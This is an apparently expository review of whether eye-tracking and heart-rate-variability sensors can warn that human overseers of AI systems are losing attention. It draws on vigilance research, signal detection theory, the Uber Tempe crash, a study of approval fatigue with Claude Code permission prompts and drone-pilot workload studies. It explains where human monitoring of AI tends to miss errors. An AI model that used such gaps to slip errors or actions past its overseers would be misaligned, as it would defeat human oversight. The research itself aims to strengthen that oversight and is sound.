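# Gaze and heart-rate variability as warnings of declining attention in human overseers of AI systems

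## What overseers of AI do, and what vigilance and workload mean

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. For example, a radiologist overrules an AI tool that has marked a suspected bleed on a head scan where the radiologist sees none. An oversight post is any job, or part of a job, in which a person must notice and correct an AI system's errors.

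Many working AI systems depend on human overseers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems across 26 fields, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The errors that overseers miss are often rare and plausible, and they can appear anywhere in hours of correct work. A practical question for anyone who runs an oversight post is whether a sensor could warn, early enough for somebody to act, that an overseer is about to miss an AI error.

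The usual candidates for detecting declining attention are heart sensors and eye trackers. A heart sensor records the timing of successive heartbeats, which can be used to calculate heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between beats. An eye tracker records where the gaze rests and how it moves, and often also records blinks and pupil size.

### Watching, approving and reviewing

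Some overseers watch a system while it runs. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design delayed braking for a full second, partly to let the operator take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian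 and start to react. In this kind of job, nothing alerts overseers when they need to intervene, so they have to notice it themselves.

Other overseers approve single actions. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's loss of close attention to these prompts as they keep coming. For a coding study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

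Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages behind that decline describe different people, and those who had got through fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment where little was at stake. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, in support of replacing the prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if these factors biased the result considerably, 13.6% is low enough that manual approval would still look unreliable.

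Overseers also review finished output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, and planted defects in some of its code. In one task, Billing, the agent had to compute a running total from a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but passed the checks supplied with the task. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not necessarily expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A reviewer can therefore be busy and conscientious but still miss a defect by testing the wrong thing.

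Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a harder case from a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first over each fly and then over the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true average, so the output fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and the team found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

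Passi and Singh sort oversight a little differently, into steering (setting the agent's instructions and limits before a run), monitoring during the run, which includes approvals, and auditing afterward. Approvals seem worth treating separately when choosing a sensor. An approval prompt appears at a known time, so an analyst can match a heartbeat or a glance to a particular decision, which is much harder when a person spends twenty minutes reading code. Steering can be left out because there is no error to catch before the run.

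### Vigilance, workload and fatigue

Vigilance is sustained readiness to detect rare events over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as a monitoring task goes on. It has several possible causes, and Gaube and colleagues say people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person at a given moment, and it can rise or drop within seconds. Fatigue is a gradual loss of capacity caused by work, lost sleep or time of day.

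A person can lose vigilance without being overworked or tired, though everyday speech tends to blur the three. The Tempe operator appears to have been neither overworked nor tired. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. She had had a seven-hour opportunity to sleep the night before and had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening. Her workload was light. The car steered itself, and its tablet required no input from her for the last 19 minutes. She had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. An alarm for drowsiness or heavy mental effort would presumably not have sounded before the crash.

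Her case doesn't fit neatly with the textbook vigilance decrement, though, in which a person keeps trying to watch but detects less. She was following a television show. The NTSB treated her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a system that seldom fails. The case establishes only that a rested person with little to do may still miss the one event that matters.

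Oversight can also be short and demanding. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave overseers of an AI grading system twenty minutes to check two sets of 41 student answers, or less than fifteen seconds an answer. Demand is high from the start and fatigue has little time to build, so haste is the likelier cause of any missed errors. Faas and colleagues also note that oversight over long periods can become monotonous, and they adopt a requirement from Sterz and colleagues that effective overseers be in charge of their own conduct, which a fatigued or drunk person is not. Under that requirement, rest is necessary for good oversight but not sufficient.

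"Approval fatigue" is an awkward name in this light, because a wide-awake person can fall into the habit of clicking. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the tool presents for approval. Tiredness would not easily produce a gap of that size between two kinds of request in the same product. (Plans may simply deserve rejection more often, so this is a hint at most.)

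A builder must therefore distinguish how hard a person is working, how well they are attending, and whether they catch the error. Dissanayake and colleagues note that people's own reports, behaviour, bodily signals and performance need not match. A sensor that tracks workload closely could still be useless as a warning of missed errors.

### Two ways to miss an error

When an overseer detects fewer errors, saying that they are "attending less well" doesn't distinguish between two possible causes. They may have become worse at telling errors from correct output, or they may see errors as clearly as before but have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, using the terms sensitivity (how well they can detect errors) and response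 bias (their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive). Sensitivity is measured by discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), and response bias by the response criterion, c.

The model behind them assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. For correct outputs, this evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. For erroneous outputs, it follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher centre. The distance between the two centres is d′. The overseer flags an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and c is how far that threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means that the overseer demands more evidence before flagging an output.

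Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities, neither of which can be observed directly. The hit rate H is the share of errors the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs the overseer flags.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. About 84% of the area under the curve lies below +1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

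A hypothetical overseer, A, catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct outputs. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½ × (1 − 1) = 0. Overseer B catches 69% and wrongly flags 6.7%. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.067) about −1.5, d′ is again 2, but c is 0.5. B misses more errors than A only because B is more reluctant to flag outputs. Overseer C catches 69% like B but wrongly flags 16% like A. The table shows how all three would perform on an imaginary batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

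| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 20 | 157 of 980 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 14 of 20 | 66 of 980 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 157 of 980 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Counting only the caught errors would give B and C the same rating. C is worse at telling good output from bad, and might need rest, more time or a better display, while B might only need assurance that false flags are welcome. An A could easily turn into a B, because errors are so rare that nine in ten of A's flags are wrong, and colleagues will complain. B may be just as alert as A, in which case a sensor that responds to alertness would not detect a difference between them.

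Anthropic reports a hit rate of 13.6% but no false-alarm rate, which leaves both d′ and c unknown. For the same reason, the later decline in hits could reflect a lower d′, a shift in the criterion, or both. Suppose the early testers refused 3% of safe commands, which is the rate at which Claude Code users in general reject permission prompts. If the late testers refused only 0.5% of safe commands, d′ would be about 0.9 in both groups and the criterion would account for the whole decline. If the late testers also refused 3%, d′ would have dropped from 0.9 to about 0.2. Only a count of the safe commands refused by early and late testers could distinguish these explanations.

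Even an attentive overseer cannot catch every error. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. In the fruit-fly case, the output file alone held no evidence of the fault, so a reviewer who had only that file would have had a d′ of zero, however alert they were. For the purposes of a warning, a missed error is therefore one that was open to the overseer's inspection and still went uncorrected.

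### From declining attention to a caught error

A warning prevents a missed error only if, after the overseer's attention declines, the recorded signal changes, the alarm sounds, the overseer recovers, and the overseer then catches the error. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would prevent about 41% of the misses that the decline would otherwise cause.

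Uber built a chain of this kind after the crash. Its test cars already had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video, so a usable signal never led to an alarm. The new cameras tracked the operator's attentiveness in real time. When the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sent an alert into the car and a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second operator back in each car. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the failings in oversight, but it based this on their design rather than on a count of errors caught.

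In the Tempe crash, the operator's final glance downward began about six seconds before impact. By the NTSB's braking figures, the car had to be braking at full force by about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An alarm set to go off after three seconds of looking down would have left her roughly one second to look up, recognise a pedestrian and brake, which is probably too little. But on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. An alarm connected to a supervisor would have gone off then, many minutes before anyone was in danger.

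Gaze direction is a good signal in a car because a driver who is looking at a phone cannot see the road. It is a poor signal in the other two jobs, because a tester who approves a dangerous command has most likely looked at the prompt, and a reviewer who misses the refund fault may have read every line of the code. For them the signal has to reflect something subtler than where they look, and whether heart or eye recordings do so has to be tested. Reviewers have more time than drivers to recover from a lapse, since the fault has no effect until someone uses the code. But a reviewer who never thought of testing a refund may have been fully attentive throughout, in which case there was no decline in attention to detect.

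## Working out how attention fails in a given oversight post

Whether a sensor can warn of a missed error depends on why the overseer would miss it. Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement for about eighty years, but mostly with tasks far simpler than checking an AI system's work. Before choosing a sensor, a builder needs to know what those experiments established and how closely the overseer's job resembles the tasks they used.

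### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes his Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one equal step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, which the participant had to report. There were twelve skips in twenty minutes, so about one step in a hundred was a signal.

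Mackworth had some participants watch for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after the first half-hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the break recovered completely. Others waited for telephone instructions while they watched. After an hour, they received a single message urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference.

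People must be able to reverse at least part of the loss without a rest, since a telephone message doesn't give them one. That is encouraging for a warning system, because an alarm also interrupts. But waiting for the call lowered the group's detection overall.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. Detection declined by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of that loss within 15 minutes and nearly all within 35. Losses were larger when the eyes had to follow a moving pointer, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue, and largest when the signal was a very brief pause in the pointer's movement. These averages are rough because few of the studies had properly measured detection before the watch began. Teichner instead used the highest detection rate from the first half-hour as the starting point, which builds in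 some decline because the highest of several noisy figures tends to precede lower ones.

Some tasks produce a decrement much sooner. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most pictures in a stream last 0.8 seconds and the observer reports the few that last 1.12 seconds. Detection declines within three minutes.

The typical curve of declining performance describes groups better than individuals. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites Parasuraman and Jiang's observation that one person's performance seldom follows it. Group averages can be used to schedule breaks but not to warn that a particular overseer's attention is declining, which is the main reason to record data from that person.

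### Why detection declines

Resource-depletion theories hold that watching for a faint signal is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the person can replenish it. They predict a steeper decline when the task is more demanding or the person is short of sleep, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments that found both. Underload theories hold that watching is dull, and that a bored person carries on mechanically while attention drifts, often into mind wandering. They predict that a more varied or engaging task should help, and some experiments have found this too. In some of these, people reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on.

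In 2015, Thomson and colleagues proposed a resource-control account that tries to accommodate both sets of results. It assumes that a person's total capacity stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal. As this control weakens with time, capacity moves from the task to unrelated thoughts. The person may be as mentally busy as before, so a sensor that responds to total effort could miss the shift. Few studies have tested the account, and it does not explain very concretely why control should weaken.

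Opportunity-cost models emphasise motivation. They propose that people weigh the value of continuing against whatever else they could be doing, mostly without being aware of it. Rewards and tempting alternatives should then affect attention more than hours on duty do. The Tempe operator's television show fits this account well, although a single case can't decide between theories.

Another explanation, which involves no loss of capacity or interest, is that people begin a vigil expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn the true frequency. Craig suggested this in 1978 after analysing 30 studies, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) discusses it as probability matching. Similarly, a wide-awake overseer could become slower to flag an AI system's outputs after learning over several weeks that the system is nearly always right.

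A decline in detections fits all these accounts, so telling them apart takes a more elaborate experiment. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people do a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes while also responding to targets, which came quickly in some stretches and slowly in others. If overload causes the decline, it should appear mainly when targets come quickly. If underload does, it should appear mainly when they come slowly. If people are instead moving their effort to wherever it seems most worthwhile, one task may improve as the other gets worse. The results gave some support to all three accounts, so they did not show which is correct.

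After reviewing 75 years of this work, Klein and Feltmate agree with earlier writers that no single explanation will cover it. For a particular post, a cruder comparison of the errors missed in busy and quiet hours may be enough. If overseers miss more in the busiest hours, a measure of high workload is worth trying. If they miss more in the quiet hours, low workload is the danger sign, and an alarm triggered by high effort would go off at the wrong times.

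### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Researchers have also disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals as the watch went on, but no worse at telling signals from non-signals, an ability measured by d′. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who had observers watch for brief pauses in a clock hand, concluded that d′ fell. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In his analysis, d′ declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found some loss of d′ in the vast majority, across many kinds of task.

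Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses could be artefacts, because false alarms are so rare in most modern vigilance tasks that they have almost no room to decrease. Suppose an observer catches 84% of signals and wrongly flags 2 in 1,000 non-signals. Later the observer becomes more reluctant to report signals, so hits drop to 63% and false alarms to 2 in 10,000. By the formulas in the previous section, d′ is about 3.9 both times. But if each half of the watch contains only 100 non-signals, the experimenter will probably record no false alarms in either half. Only the hit rate then appears to change, so the calculated d′ drops by about 0.7.

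Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they analysed only the responses to targets and these lures, d′ no longer fell, but the criterion still shifted. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal the next year. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with the rebuttal. They say that Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature and that it is unwarranted to reject falling d′ altogether, but they accept that a measured loss can be an artefact.

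An overseer may also stop attending entirely for stretches of the watch. Such lapses lower the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, which can look like both a drop in d′ and a rise in criterion. Overseer A from the previous section catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct outputs. If A stops attending for 30% of the time and flags nothing during that time, the hit rate drops to 59% and the false-alarm rate to 11%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.4 instead of 2 and a criterion of 0.5 instead of 0, although A's judgment while attending has not changed.

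In 2021, McCarley and Yamani separated lapses of attention, loss of sensitivity (d′) and a stricter criterion by varying the strength of the signal. A person who is not attending will miss even an obvious signal, whereas a small loss of d′ or a stricter criterion mostly affects detection of faint ones. McCarley and Yamani found that all three contributed to the decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that later studies using the same method found good evidence only for the stricter criterion and lapses.

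A sensor could plausibly detect a lapse through the eyes or heart, because a lapse is a change in the person's state. A stricter criterion, like overseer B's, may come with no such change. If the more recent studies are right, a sensor of alertness could address only part of the decrement, even in the laboratory.

### Laboratory vigils and real posts

The table compares the Clock Test with two hypothetical but fairly typical posts. A remote-vehicle monitor sits in an office, watches camera views from several driverless vehicles, and intervenes when one goes wrong. A reviewer of AI-written code reads proposed changes to a program and approves or rejects them.

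| Feature | Clock Test | Remote-vehicle monitor | Reviewer of AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | One step a second | Continuous video | A few changes an hour, at the reviewer's pace |
| Rarity of errors | About 1 step in 100 | Perhaps one in many hours | Minor faults common, serious ones rare |
| Definition of an error | Exact | Clear for some hazards, unclear for others | Often unclear until someone finds it |
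| Time an error stays visible | About a second | Seconds | Hours or longer |
| Length of watch | Up to two hours | Most of a shift | Many short sessions |
| Interruptions | Almost none | Alerts and calls | Messages and meetings |
| Other duties | None | Reports, contact with passengers | The reviewer's own programming |
| Expertise | Brief instruction | Weeks of training | Years of practice |
| Accountability | None outside the experiment | An injury and an inquiry | A name on the approval |
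| Time to judge one item | A glance | A glance to several seconds | Minutes of reasoning |

Pace is probably the most important of these differences. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection is worse, and declines faster, when events come quickly, and that several researchers consider event rate the dominant influence on performance. Signals are easier to detect the longer they stay visible, up to about four seconds. In both event rate and signal duration, the vehicle monitor's work is much closer to a vigil than the code reviewer's. Adding displays has had inconsistent effects. When Jerison gave observers three displays to watch, detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. These results are not enough to predict how well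 a person would monitor six vehicles.

Interruptions and practice can both help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect a target automatically, after which their detection held steady throughout the vigil. This training requires a target that always looks the same, which is true of a few vehicle faults but hardly any programming errors.

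The effect of real stakes is harder to study, because people in an experiment know that nothing will happen if they miss something. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline and found only four that had looked for it in real work. A wartime report described a decline among radar operators, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. Airport baggage screeners who could stop when they chose, within an hour, detected about as many simulated threats as colleagues on 20-minute turns. Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

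Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of the women, so the targets were about as rare as Mackworth's skips. The specialists' rate of finding cancers did not measurably change over as many as 200 cases without a substantial break. By the 200th case, they recalled 3.2% of women for further tests, down from 4.7% at the start, and spent 55 seconds on each case, down from 74. Their criterion appears to have risen while d′ held steady. A higher criterion should reduce hits, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that these specialists recall women so readily that raising it a little excludes only those with the faintest signs.

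The contrast with the laboratory is striking because the profession is the same. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments with between 8 and 22 readers each, and the later study lists it among those that found a decrement. The English data are limited, though, because specialists chose their own breaks, so anyone who felt their attention slipping could stop. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who must keep watching.

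Hancock has argued since 2013 that the decrement is iatrogenic (caused by the treatment), because experimenters create it by imposing a vigil that people would not otherwise keep. The mammography results lend him some support. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites contrary evidence from studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring, in which people also detected fewer critical events over time under realistic conditions. Both sides could be right about different jobs. Drivers and surveillance operators, like Mackworth's observers, cannot set the pace, and the events they watch for can pass before they notice, whereas a mammogram stays available until the reader has finished with it. This evidence suggests that a remote-vehicle monitor will show something like the classic decrement, while a code reviewer will become faster and less inclined to object.

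Even that is an extrapolation for someone reviewing code. Security staff inspect an X-ray image for three to five seconds, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, and the median time for a mammogram in the English study was 36 seconds. Neither task resembles spending twenty minutes working out what a piece of code will do, and Mackworth's half-hour should not become a rule for that work.

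### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, observers caught a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms.

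Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on the multiple-decision model of visual search. According to this model, when targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner, but their d′ stays the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that the same two changes occur as a session goes on, which would explain why the specialists became quicker and more reluctant to recall.

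The rarity of targets and time on task can also compound each other. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people monitored a display in blocks of about two minutes. When each block had 16 targets, they missed 29% at first and about 17% later, presumably because they improved with practice. When each block had only two, misses rose from 40% to 76%. Percentages based on two targets per block are rough, but the difference between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

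The effect is awkward for anyone overseeing an AI system that keeps improving. Suppose the system's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, which causes the overseer's miss rate to rise from 20% to 40%. In 1,000 outputs, the number of missed errors falls from 10 to 4. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the overseer now contributes less, and someone who looked only at the miss rate might wrongly conclude that the overseer had become less alert. Experience with frequent errors may offset some of this. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better even after signals became rare.

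### Three kinds of miss

Researchers divide the reading of a mammogram into search, recognition and decision. An overseer can fail in search by not looking at the error, in recognition by looking at it without noticing anything wrong, or in decision by examining the output and misjudging it. The following procedure sorts the misses at a post by the stage that failed.

1. Collect errors that overseers missed, from incident reports and later corrections. For each one, record where it was visible and for how long. Leave out any error that the overseer had no means of seeing.
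2. Find out whether the overseer looked at the right place in that time. Gaze recordings are best for this, but a log of which files or camera views were open can rule some cases out.
3. If the overseer did look, search for signs that they examined what they saw, such as going back to it, running a test or asking a colleague. A brief look with no such sign suggests that they did not notice the error. If they examined the output and still approved it, they misjudged it. People who had a suspicion and let it pass belong here too.
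4. Some time later, give similar errors to the same people when they are rested, mixed with correct outputs so that they cannot simply flag everything. If they still can't tell the two apart, they lack the knowledge, the time or the tools, and greater alertness would not have helped.

Step 3 will leave some doubtful cases, because a person can look at something for a long time without thinking about it. Counting these cases separately is better than forcing them into a category.

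A remote-vehicle monitor might have six camera views, one of which shows a vehicle drifting towards a closed lane for eight seconds. If the monitor checks each view for three seconds in strict rotation, a full round takes 18 seconds and each view goes unwatched for 15 of them. Even a perfectly alert monitor would therefore miss about 39% of eight-second errors, because they would fall entirely within that gap, and a sensor would have no decline in attention to detect. Fewer views or an automatic alert would help more than a sensor here. A sensor is more likely to detect a decline when the monitor stops rotating and stares at one view, or looks away from the screens.

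The monitor might also look straight at the drifting vehicle while thinking about something else. Gaze direction would not reveal this, but pupil size, blinks or heartbeats conceivably could. Or the monitor might see the drift and wrongly assume that the vehicle will correct itself, as it has many times before. A state sensor cannot detect this mistake, because the monitor is paying attention.

The code reviewer can fail in the same ways, though probably in different proportions. A reviewer may skip a file, which the reviewing software can often detect without any sensor on the person. Late in the day, a reviewer may read every line mechanically and take in little, and a state sensor might catch this. But a reviewer who missed the refund fault in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study may simply have misjudged the code. Because code stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants,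 misjudgments probably make up a larger share of misses here than in the vehicle post.

Before buying a state sensor, a reviewing team can estimate the most it could achieve by counting missed errors of each of the three kinds. If 10 of the team's last 50 missed errors were in code that nobody looked at, 10 were in code that someone read without noticing the fault, and 30 were misjudgments, then a flawless sensor could have helped with at most 20. The true number would be lower, because some of the code went unread for lack of time.

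## Measuring workload in drone operators

Some drone operators steer a single aircraft by hand, while others supervise several that mostly fly themselves, which is close to overseeing an AI system. Researchers have recorded eye and heart signals in both kinds of work, usually to measure workload rather than vigilance. Accident records help explain the focus on workload. *A review of physiological measures for mental workload assessment in aviation* (Luzzani, Buraioli and colleagues, 2024) cites figures linking 60–80% of fatal aviation accidents to human error. About half of those happen during take-off and landing, when the crew is busiest. An overseer of an AI system, however, may miss an error in a quiet hour, so anyone building a warning system needs to know whether signals that track workload also reveal a loss of attention.

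### A wearable system for drone pilots

Duval, Paas and colleagues (2022) built a system to record drone pilots while they fly, described in *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots*. They wanted flight schools to use it outdoors, where most drone flying happens. In a cockpit, the instruments stay in fixed places, so it is easy to determine from eye tracking which one the pilot is looking at. A drone pilot stands in the open and follows a moving aircraft, so the eye tracker gives only a position in a camera image, and a separate step is needed to identify what is there.

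The pilot wears a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal, and glasses that record gaze, pupil size and video of the scene ahead. Duval and colleagues trained object-detection software on 909 images to find the drone, its controller, a robot arm and a wheeled robot in each video frame and draw a box around each. If the gaze falls inside a box, the system records that the pilot is looking at that object. It can also draw one larger region around several objects to show whether the pilot is following the action in general. When people oversee AI systems, this kind of record could help separate errors the overseer never looked at from errors they looked at but didn't notice.

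The software processes the signals as they arrive. It measures pupil size in one-second windows and subtracts the person's median size during a rest of at least 30 seconds. It processes the heart signal 30 seconds at a time to calculate the intervals between beats, the heart rate and the breathing rate. The live outputs do not include SDNN, the measure of heart-rate variability that Duval and colleagues report, although software could calculate it from the intervals. The object detection was accurate, but on the test computer the fastest version handled eight frames a second and the newest only one, which is too slow to follow quick glances.

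Duval and colleagues tested the system indoors, in a long room with a three-metre ceiling, although it was meant for outdoor use. Eight people flew a small drone around the robot arm as many times as they could in one minute. After two practice tasks, the arm moved back and forth, from side to side, or in a slalom. Four participants had at least 15 hours of flying experience and were classed as experts, while the other four were classed as novices. The table gives the average results. A wider pupil and a lower SDNN are the usual signs of a higher workload.

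| Group and measure | Back and forth | Side to side | Slalom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: circles flown | 10.75 | 12.75 | 8.25 |
| Novices: pupil size | Largest | Smallest | Between |
| Novices: SDNN | Lowest | Highest | Between |
| Novices: gaze shifts | 243 | 273 | 222 |
| Experts: circles flown | 12.25 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Experts: pupil size | Between | Smallest | Largest |
| Experts: SDNN | Highest | Lower | Lower |
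| Experts: gaze shifts | 309 | 339 | 357 |

Across all eight people, pupils were widest and circles fewest in the slalom, so Duval and colleagues concluded it was the hardest task. SDNN showed only a small trend in the same direction between the back-and-forth task and the slalom. Experts moved their gaze more often than novices but concentrated it on a smaller area, which may mean they scanned more efficiently.

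The group results are harder to interpret. Among novices, both signals indicated that the back-and-forth task was the most demanding, but performance was worst in the slalom. Experts had the widest pupils in the slalom, but they flew about as many circles there as in the other tasks. SDNN also indicated that the back-and-forth task was the easiest of the three for experts, while pupil size indicated that the side-to-side task was.

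The order of the tasks may explain part of this. Everyone flew the slalom last, so its effects cannot be separated from those of practice, tiredness or being nearly finished. Duval and colleagues varied the order of the other two tasks, but most novices happened to fly the back-and-forth task first and most experts the side-to-side task. In both groups, SDNN was highest in the task that most members flew second. Duval and colleagues interpret this as growing familiarity, which seems plausible, but SDNN may then have reflected practice more than difficulty. Rotating the three tasks through all six possible orders would have largely avoided the problem.

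With four people in a group, one unusual person can reverse an average, and Duval and colleagues report no significance tests. They also did not test whether any signal predicted an error. Three participants crashed the drone, the closest event in the study to a missed error, but they just restarted the task. The task was five minutes of active flying with no rare event to detect, so it could not show much about vigilance. The study is best read as a demonstration that the equipment works together, with some suggestive differences between pilots.

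Duval and colleagues published a revised version at a robotics conference in 2023, reporting the same results from the same eight people. It adds that they had expected gaze to become steadier and heart-rate variability to fall as the tasks got harder. They had no specific expectations about expertise. The gaze prediction fits the novices, who shifted their gaze least in the slalom, but not the experts, who shifted theirs most. The revision doesn't add an outdoor test or an analysis of errors.

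Outdoors, changing sunlight would alter pupil size, and more bodily movement would alter the heartbeat. Recording people at work is still possible with similar equipment. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) used the same model of chest strap and another make of eye-tracking glasses with train drivers, both in a simulator and on real track. In both settings, it measured how quickly drivers reacted to visual targets placed beside the track. An outdoor drone study could use a similar test as a measure of attention to compare with the eye and heart signals.

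### Tracking targets from a ground station

Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues (2015), in *Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation*, ran a better-controlled study for the US Air Force. Six students and recent graduates had to keep a simulated aircraft's camera on a motorcyclist. They clicked on the video to move the camera, and the aircraft circled the spot automatically. In half of the trials, they tracked two riders with two aircraft. The riders took either a straight country road or a winding city route where buildings sometimes hid them, in clear or hazy weather. Participants also answered spoken questions, mostly arithmetic. Each completed 32 trials of about seven minutes in a balanced order, which removes most of the ordering problem in the Duval study.

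Adding a second rider had the largest effect. The workload ratings in the table come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure.

| Measure | One rider | Two riders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 1,000 | 874 | 688 | Yes |
| Self-rated workload (1–100) | 32 | 55 | Yes |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70.0 | 71.4 | No |
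| Heart-rate variability (a beat-to-beat measure, not SDNN) | 0.0555 | 0.0517 | Yes |
| Blink duration (milliseconds) | 109.9 | 100.5 | Yes |
| Blinks per minute | 21.7 | 16.3 | No (p = 0.10) |
| Pupil diameter (millimetres) | 3.84 | 4.09 | Yes |

The city routes produced smaller changes in the same directions. The drop in blink rate there was significant, but the change in pupil size was not. Heart rate did not respond to any of the changes in difficulty. But in *Physiological Characterization of Need for Assistance in Rescue Missions with Drones*, a simulator study, the average interval between heartbeats shortened as workload rose, meaning the heart beat faster. Heart rate therefore seems to follow workload in some drone tasks but not others.

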